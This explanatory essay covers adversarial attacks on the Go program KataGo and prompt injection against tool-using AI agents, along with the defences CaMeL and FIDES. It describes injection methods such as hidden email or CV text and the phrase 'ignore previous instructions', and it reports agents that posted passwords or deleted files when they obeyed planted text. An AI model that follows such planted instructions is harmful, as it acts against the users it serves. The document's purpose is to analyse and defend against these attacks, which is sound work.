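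Other programs enforce a rule that is itself the standard. A proof checker tests whether each step of an argument follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. An argument that passes every test is a proof, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising an invalid one. Similarly, if an access-control rule lets only the people on a list open a file, a persuasive request from anyone else makes no difference.

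These programs can still fail if the code has a bug, an attacker steals a password from someone on the list, or a mathematician mistranslates a theorem into the checker's language and ends up with a valid proof of the wrong statement. But engineers can fix a bug permanently, while they can never complete a list of suspicious words.

Skeptics can fairly cite these programs as symbolic systems that withstand attack. However, most of the tasks that made deep learning famous have no exact rule to enforce. For example, nobody has managed to define a turtle in terms of pixels. Designers can sometimes use exact rules for part of a task, and *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that rules on where an agent's tools may get their inputs resisted prompt injection better than detectors of malicious text.

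### How KataGo chooses a move

The game of Go has exact rules, but playing it well requires fuzzy judgement. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured. A short program can apply these rules perfectly, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to search, so a strong program has to estimate who is winning.

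KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it, joins a neural network to explicit tree search. The network estimates how promising each possible move is and how likely the player is to win. The search explores possible continuations one position at a time, and Go programmers call each of these steps a visit. When it is KataGo's turn in an imagined continuation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

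average estimated chance of winning + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n).

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the move, N is the number of positions searched so far from this point, n is the number searched after that move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high p but have hardly been searched.

Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. With more than about 128 visits per move, it is stronger than any human.

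### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second Go program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could put any position into that network and see the output, but did not use its weights. They trained the adversary first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

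The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary exploited a scoring rule for computer Go that gives a player no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even doomed ones. It secured one corner and left a few stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after its last move was above 99.5%.

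Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule by hand that forbade KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory that the opponent could never take. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the rule also kept KataGo from passing in a standoff known as seki, where passing is often the right move because whoever plays first in the shared space loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. In one example, KataGo lost by 25.5 points but would have won by 8.5 if it had passed.

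The team's best-known adversary, also trained against the modified program, learned a different attack that also worked on the original. It builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
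|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Even so, the adversary won most games against a KataGo that searched more than 2,400 times as much as in the second row. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

More search helped KataGo avoid some mistakes. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had made a losing mistake with 1,600 visits and retested it with more. It chose a correct move in five positions with 50,000 visits and in seven with 250,000. But an adversary trained against more search set deeper traps, and the average distance from KataGo's last chance to save the game to the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4.

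Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* brought the result to a wider public.

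The adversary itself is a poor Go player. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, a novice on the team beat it convincingly.

### Three defences and a later network

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

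Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the second, they trained KataGo for nine rounds against an adversary that also kept improving. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu and others had suspected that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design, which passes information mainly between neighbouring points.

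The table gives results for ring attacks. The last column compares the compute used to train the attacker with the compute used to train its target.

| Defence | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
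| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer program had relatively little training, while its attacker built on the work that went into the original attack on KataGo.

Each defence worked against the attacks it had been built for. After nine rounds of adversarial training, the target lost only a few percent of its games to earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with 5% of the target's compute, still beat it 81% of the time when the target searched with 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, that adversary won only 4% of its games, so search and adversarial training together mostly stopped an attack that either alone might not have stopped.

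Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not use rings. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. An amateur could avoid this mistake, and could usually escape a ring attack by capturing the small group inside first.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reported a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 existing games played by the ring adversary, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 23.9% against the mixed network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. However, the team did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and new adversaries had defeated all three of the earlier defences.

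### Was the network or the search at fault?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the original attack, told the *Financial Times* that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads, reports that KataGo systematically misjudges large groups connected in a ring. One explanation is that the network never learned a proper concept of a connected group.

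Wu suggested that this could happen if the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information would return to where it started, and the network might count the same liberties repeatedly, making the group look much safer than it is. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* also treats the failure as one of concept learning, but argues that double counting can't fully explain it, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group.

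In early 2023, Marcus wrote in *David beats Go-liath* that the defeat was a reminder that nobody can be sure deep-learning systems will generalize to new circumstances. The case fits his 2018 diagnosis better than altered photographs do. Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's training had included few of them. Even after training on them, KataGo often failed against variations that people found only subtly different.

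The evidence does not show that KataGo lost because it lacked symbolic methods. In games decided by the passing trick, the adversary's network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right, while KataGo's estimate was far off. The adversary's network was smaller than KataGo's but had trained on such games. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause was KataGo's training against copies of itself, because they share its mistakes and so rarely expose them.

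The opposite reading is that KataGo already had a symbolic component, and it was not enough. Its search applies the rules of Go exactly, but it depends on the network to select which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions it reaches. If several moves look equally good, the search gives each a share of the visits roughly proportional to the probability the network assigns it. A move with a probability of 1% gets about 1% of the visits, and a line that needs two such moves gets about 0.01%. With 4,096 visits, that is less than one visit on average. Ten million visits would give the line about 1,000, but a line that needed four such moves would get only 0.1. Real searches redirect visits as they find problems, but this illustrates how a network's error can keep the search from examining the moves that would reveal it.

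KataGo already had hand-written modules for some Go concepts when the ring attack beat it. One works out ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early and Go networks often misread, and another supplies liberty counts to the network. These modules fixed some of KataGo's weaknesses but did not stop the attack, which weakens the reply a skeptic could make, that search is the wrong kind of symbolic component and KataGo needed explicit concepts. Wang and colleagues note that programmers can write such modules only for weaknesses they know about, and the team did not know about this one until it had trained the adversary.

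### The missing comparison

A purely symbolic Go program might count the liberties of a ring correctly, but it would be too weak for a useful comparison. GNU Go, a traditional program built on hand-written knowledge, plays like a casual club player. Wang and colleagues put a replica of AlphaZero, a program similar to KataGo, 2,099 points above it on the Elo scale. The standard formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

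1 / (1 + 10^(2,099/400)),

or about one win in 180,000 games. An attacker doesn't need a trick to beat GNU Go.

Chess would allow a closer comparison, because programs that relied on search and hand-written evaluation could beat a world champion by 1997. Wang and colleagues proposed trying their attack on other games, but they and Tseng's team ran experiments only on Go.

No purely symbolic system handles photographs or conversation well enough for a fair comparison with neural networks under attack. A classifier's robust accuracy can never exceed its ordinary accuracy, since a picture it gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under one. To match the best defended network on CIFAR-10, a hand-written classifier would therefore have to name at least about 74% of the pictures correctly without an attack. A hand-written chatbot might never explain how to make a weapon, but only because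 it could explain very little, so this would not show that it can resist attacks.

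## Are tool-using agents hybrids, and why does prompt injection still work on them?

In a broad sense, AI agents are hybrids, because they join a language model to ordinary software that follows exact rules. The software does little to stop prompt injection, since the model's output determines what the software does. OpenAI has made attacks much less likely to succeed by training its models to resist them, but determined attackers still get through.

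### The agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle:

1. A program gives the model a text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's goal and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and how to use it.
3. Ordinary software carries out the call.
4. The program adds the result to the text, and the cycle starts again.

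Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email. The agent opens the messages, and each becomes part of the text the model reads. If one of them contains an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger, the model may write a tool call that does so. The email software then sends the statement, because the call is valid and nothing in it shows that the user never asked for it.

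Researchers have found weaknesses like this in widely used products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. Hidden text in an email could make Copilot send confidential data to an attacker without the victim clicking on anything.

An attack can also spread, because one agent's output may be another agent's input. According to Cross, OpenAI's red team found instructions that, in simulations, made agents pursue an attacker's goal and copy the instructions into email replies, files and Slack posts.

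### Do agents count as hybrids?

Marcus thinks tool-using agents are hybrids. In 2025 he argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they did better when they could run code. In 2026 he praised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as another success for the hybrid approach.

He has a good case on ordinary reliability. A language model may make a mistake multiplying two long numbers, but a code interpreter will not. If a coding agent writes a faulty program, a compiler may reject it or a test may fail, and the model can use the error message to try again. A one-line program would have handled the odd numbers that his networks got wrong in his 1997 experiment, and an agent can now write and run one.

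In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six kinds, partly by which component calls the other. In KataGo, a search program calls a neural network to evaluate positions. In DeepProbLog, a network turns a picture into symbols and passes them to a logic program. Agents best fit a third arrangement, in which a network calls a symbolic system when needed.

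But one of Kautz's six kinds of neurosymbolic system covers any network that takes in and produces symbols. That includes language models, which read and write words, so even a plain chatbot would count. Fitting Kautz's scheme therefore doesn't prove that a system has the design the skeptics wanted.

There is a strong argument that tool-using agents are not the hybrids Marcus proposed. He wanted symbolic machinery to handle inference and abstraction, but in an agent the network still interprets the goal, judges what a web page means and chooses the next step. The tools only carry out its requests, so they can extend what the agent does without improving its judgment about which instructions to trust.

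Either view is defensible, but it has to apply to agents' failures as well as their successes. If Claude Code's achievements are evidence for hybrids, then successful prompt injections are failures of hybrids, and adding symbolic components does not in general stop a system from being fooled. If agents are not real hybrids because a neural network controls them, then neither their achievements nor their failures are evidence about whether the skeptics' remedy works.

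A skeptic could consistently hold that tools make agents more capable and that a different kind of hybrid would make them secure. This claim is more specific than the one Marcus made about code interpreters, and the success of coding agents does not test it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The symbolic parts of an agent catch some mistakes that produce errors, such as a missing bracket in a program. But an injected command to forward a bank statement runs without error, so the tool executes it just as it would a legitimate request. By default, only the model can tell the two apart, and it is also the component under attack.

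In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the model is hard to protect. He wrote the post because he found that many security professionals mistook prompt injection for a new version of an old problem.

The old problem, SQL injection, affects websites that use a database. SQL is the language programs use to give databases commands. A careless program might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a box marked "name". If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it and reveal or change its contents.

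Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database then treats the name as data, even if it looks like a command. This works because the database already processes commands and data differently, so the program only has to keep them apart.

A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the preceding text, whether that text came from the developer, the user or a stranger's web page. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score job applications. An applicant could hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. The model receives both the recruiter's request and the applicant's sentence as text, and has to infer from the content and context which one to follow.

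Developers can label outside content as data, train models to prioritize genuine instructions, or try to detect attacks. David C says the first two make attacks harder, but he describes all three as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not inherently make one. He is most doubtful about blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can endlessly reword them, which is also how spammers beat keyword filters.

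He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain control of any tool the agent can use, and to enforce rules outside the model that limit what those tools can do.

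David C's argument explains why developers cannot guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, but it does not establish how often attacks succeed. A network that receives instructions and data in one stream can still learn to treat commands in a stranger's email as suspect. David C writes only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

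OpenAI has made a similar forecast about its own products. After it launched the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what the browser's agent did. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's response that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI and David C therefore agree with the skeptics that the weakness will last, but David C's explanation differs from Marcus's. A planted instruction may be a plain English sentence much like millions in the training data, and the model may interpret it correctly. The model fails by following an instruction from the wrong person, which has little to do with how far the input is from the training data or whether the model lacks a concept.

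The software around a model can also introduce weaknesses. Cross reports that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, a framework for connecting models to tools. The way the framework turned the model's output into tool calls let an attacker use prompt injection to run unauthorised code. A chatbot without tools would not have had these flaws. Programmers can fix them permanently, unlike the model's tendency to confuse instructions with data.

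### What attackers achieved in public contests

In Gray Swan's 2025 contest on agents, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Andy Zou's talk about the contest, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives the attack success rate as 100% because every agent committed a violation at some point, though each violation took about 25 conversations on average.

The violations could be serious, such as posting passwords on social media, making private folders public or deleting a user's files. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker could develop one against a weak model, then try it on a stronger one. However, some contestants attacked as the agent's own user, which is closer to a jailbreak than to the prompt injection an innocent user would face.

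The UK's AI Security Institute found that more capable models were only slightly more resistant to attacks from this contest. If agents were vulnerable mainly because their models were not clever enough to spot a trick, the more capable models should have been much more resistant.

A later Gray Swan contest focused on instructions planted in outside content. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran it with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

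The requirement to hide the attack makes this contest more realistic. If an agent reports only that it has finished summarising the email, its user does not know that it also emailed a password to a stranger, and so has no reason to change the password.

Companies that sell AI security products have published more alarming results. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. The researchers' employer, Alice, has a commercial interest in the problem, but the result need not conflict with a low success rate per attempt.

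Developers' own figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat reviewed the disclosures of four companies and found that they use different tests. Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 with attacks from Gray Swan, an attack tool called Shade and a browser test with 129 environments, while OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.5 with an internal test of its connections to other services. A lower number from one company may only mean that it used easier attacks.

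### How much training has helped

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence on training. In 2026 it built GPT-Red, a language model that specialises in attacking other models, and trained it against defenders that had to resist planted instructions while doing their assigned tasks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that robustness improved when they jointly increased the attacker's search for each attack, the computing power used in training, and the number of simulated settings.

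OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios on a replica of the later Gray Swan contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The Decoder describes a test in which GPT-Red took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed the prices and cancelled other customers' orders. Contests between people and models may therefore underestimate what a well-equipped attacker can do.

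OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 and its successors on these attacks. The next table shows their robustness to planted instructions written by GPT-Red, measured as the share of attacks that failed. The August results come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and the September result from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The October results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported by Bao Yilong (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

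| Model | Results published | Robustness | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | 96.68% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 97.06% | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.79% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 97.13% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 95.80% | 4.20% |

The progress is uneven. Astra's failure rate was about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but GPT-6 Sol did only slightly better than its predecessor, and GPT-6 Luna did worse than its own. OpenAI had said in September that both models improved substantially on the previous generation, so the October test may have used harder attacks. Capability does not explain the pattern well, since Luna, the smallest model in each family, was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models but the least robust of the GPT-6 models.

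OpenAI's models do far better when the attacker is a user trying to override the developer's instructions. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of those attacks, and GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79%. A user's message arrives in a predictable place and the model can learn to rank it below the developer's, whereas planted instructions can turn up anywhere in material the agent has to read and use.

The improvement was smaller against other people's attacks. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests, covering coding, general tool use and computer control. An attacker given 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success in the average scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally hard and attempts were independent, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. By that estimate, the per-attempt success rate fell to between a quarter and a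 third of its previous level, while the rate for GPT-Red's attacks fell to an eighteenth.

The difference is probably because models learn best to resist the attacker they train against. Even the smaller improvement may overstate the effect of training, because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The attacks were also static. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but OpenAI helped run one of the contests and tested GPT-Red on a replica of it, so the attacks may have been somewhat familiar.

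OpenAI reports its best results for dots, always-on agents powered by Astra that read email and work without supervision. The company sent them 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 contained attacks by a version of GPT-Red, and none of the attacks succeeded. In a second test, the attacker revised each email after seeing how the agent had responded, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

At Astra's earlier failure rate of 0.21%, 16,600 attacks would have produced about 35 successes. Either these attacks were weaker, or the agents' additional instructions helped. OpenAI gives dots a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and they often stopped before a risky action to ask. Human red-teamers found problems with how early versions handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the policy in response, but says some known weaknesses remain and usually take considerable preparation to exploit.

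Other developers' models have also become harder to attack. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, describes a challenge in which people tried to make an email agent reveal a secret. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included rules against following instructions in emails. All 6,000 attempts failed. No separate program enforced the rules, so they worked only if the model followed them.

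Almost all of this progress came from training neural networks, with some help from written instructions that the networks read. The tools that make agents hybrids contributed little.

A low success rate is less reassuring for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has to send each attempt from an account, which the developer can ban, but an attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page needs no account, and every agent that reads the page is another attempt. If 100,000 agents read it and 2.87% obey, the attacker controls 2,870 of them. At Astra's rate, the attacker would control 210. But the attacker may never see how the agents responded, and so have less to learn from.

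The acceptable rate of successful injections depends on what an agent can do. An occasional bad summary is a nuisance, but a single payment to a thief may be impossible to reverse. Willison agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against using agents where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

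## Can rules enforced outside the model stop prompt injection?

Rules enforced outside the model can stop planted instructions from causing particular kinds of harm, however an attacker words them. CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, let through at most 1.8% of adaptive attacks on each of five models in a 2026 test. This result is the strongest evidence for the skeptics' remedy. But CaMeL kept agents from finishing many ordinary tasks, and the language models inside it are as vulnerable to planted instructions as before.

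### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads emails, web pages or anything else a stranger might have written. The quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

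Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores it as $VAR1 and shows the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

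If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model has that tool but never receives the instruction.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use, and an attacker can still deceive the user. For example, the attacker could make the summary include a block of scrambled text, with instructions to paste it into a website to get a funny picture. The scrambled text could contain the user's private data.

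### How CaMeL handles a request

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another flaw in the pattern and designed CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

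Under the two-model pattern, the privileged model correctly plans to look up both details and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes. If someone has planted a line in them telling it to give a different address, the document goes to the attacker. The attacker has changed only the address, and the plan is still the one the user wanted.

CaMeL therefore keeps a record of where every value came from:

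1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It stores the results without showing them to the privileged model.
3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. This is a fixed rule that allows or blocks the call according to where its inputs came from and who may read them.

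For Bob's document, the record would look roughly like this:

| Step in the program | Source of the result |
|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | The notes file, which other people can edit |
| Ask the quarantined model for the document's name | The notes file |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | The notes file |
| Fetch the document | The user's files, using a name from the notes file |
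| Send the document to the address | Policy check: is the recipient trusted? |

The planted line causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The interpreter has recorded that this address came from the notes, so the policy blocks the email or requires the user's approval.

The policy would treat Bob's real address the same way, because it would also come from the notes. The interpreter cannot determine which address is genuine. A developer can reduce these false alarms by trusting the user's existing contacts.

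An attacker might instead change the document's name, so that Bob receives a list of salaries. A rule about recipients would not stop this. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, however, CaMeL also records who may read each value, so a policy can block the email if Bob has no right to see the salaries.

### AgentDojo results

AgentDojo is a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace with attacks planted in the data that agents read. *AutoDojo* reports an adaptive test on the bank, travel and Slack environments. Its attacker could not see the defence, but rewrote each injection up to six times based on how often earlier versions had worked.

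| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

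Each row shows the same language model with and without the symbolic program, which is close to the matched comparison missing from most research on hybrids. The program clearly made attacks less successful, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed by a third to three-fifths.

The adaptive attack shows the advantage of exact rules over learned filters. On GPT-4o-mini, a trained detector called PIGuard blocked every static attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. CaMeL stopped them all. Rewording an injection may hide it from a detector, but CaMeL's rules depend on where the text came from, which rewording does not change.

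All the attacks that got past CaMeL were on travel tasks, and some may not have been real failures. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was only a hotel review quoted word for word. The benchmark looked for the attacker's text in the answer, so it counted the quotation as a successful attack.

The models in the table are fairly small. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) includes stronger ones, tested in a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among teams of agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. With CaMeL protecting each agent, they succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on every model.

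On this benchmark, CaMeL has almost nothing left to improve for the strongest models. The rules are still useful because they limit what happens when a model obeys a planted instruction, which training only makes less frequent. The benchmark's attacks were static, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still fall to stronger ones.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Independent tests have found a much larger loss in performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was run on all of AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

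Many tasks fail because the privileged model has to write its program before reading anything. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem in a file can choose a new tool, whereas CaMeL can only follow steps already in the program. The model also needs to know the form of each tool's output in advance.

Policies also block tasks when nobody is attacking. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 tasks, without any injections, it completed 49, blocked 26 and got 22 wrong. A user could approve some of the blocked actions, but people who have to approve too many requests soon start clicking "yes" without reading them.

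Better models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task required 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests replacing the quarantined model with ordinary software wherever data has a fixed format.

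Some developers may reasonably choose a weaker defence that lets the agent complete more tasks. On a set of new test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 2.5% with CaMeL and 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor. The agent completed 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor. An adaptive attacker might succeed more often against the filter, but for an agent that only drafts replies, a 7.5% attack success rate might be acceptable.

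### Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, tries to recover some of the lost usefulness. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data: who may read it and who could have written it. When an agent combines two pieces, x and y, the labels follow fixed rules:

readers of the result = people who may read both x and y

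possible writers of the result = people who could have written x or y.

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. One policy allows the agent to send the summary only to Bob and Carol. Another allows an action with serious consequences only if everything that influenced it came from trusted sources.

An ordinary agent quickly runs into trouble with the second policy, because once it reads an untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted too. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with a variable name, much as Willison proposed, but it lets the planning model see trusted data.

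FIDES can also pass that model a limited answer. Suppose the user asks for a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker can make that answer wrong, but cannot use it to send an instruction, such as one to forward the inbox.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table counts only attacks they judged to be real successes and averages task completion over the four environments.

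| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50.0% |

The policies were enough to stop every attack, even with an ordinary agent. FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same policies. With o1, a stronger model, the gap grew to 16 points.

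The test made labelling easier than it would be in practice. If any attack in the benchmark used a certain kind of field, such as the body of an email, the researchers marked all fields of that kind as untrusted. A developer has to decide which data to distrust without knowing the attacks in advance.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program and that untrusted values cannot reach a tool if a policy forbids it. Both guarantees require that the software works correctly, the labels are right and the privileged model reads only trusted text. They hold even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they leave several other things unprotected.

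A malicious email may cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary. The rules can ensure that the summary reaches the right person, but not that it is accurate. Similarly, if the program contains the step "if the invoice is due, pay it", a false date on the invoice may trigger the payment unless a policy forbids it.

Rules enforced outside the model may not stop attacks that the policies don't cover. Someone has to write those policies and keep them up to date, and in some cases separating CaMeL's two models does little without them. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL when its policies were off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

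If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that other people can edit, the user has told the agent to take instructions from untrusted text, so a rule about sources cannot separate the wanted instructions from the planted ones. *AutoDojo* found such open-ended requests the most dangerous for undefended agents. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 79.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and 32.3% when the request specified everything.

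In *The LLMbda Calculus*, the privileged model was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. It wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The program followed CaMeL's design, but it gave control to whoever had written the file, so only the policies could stop an attack.

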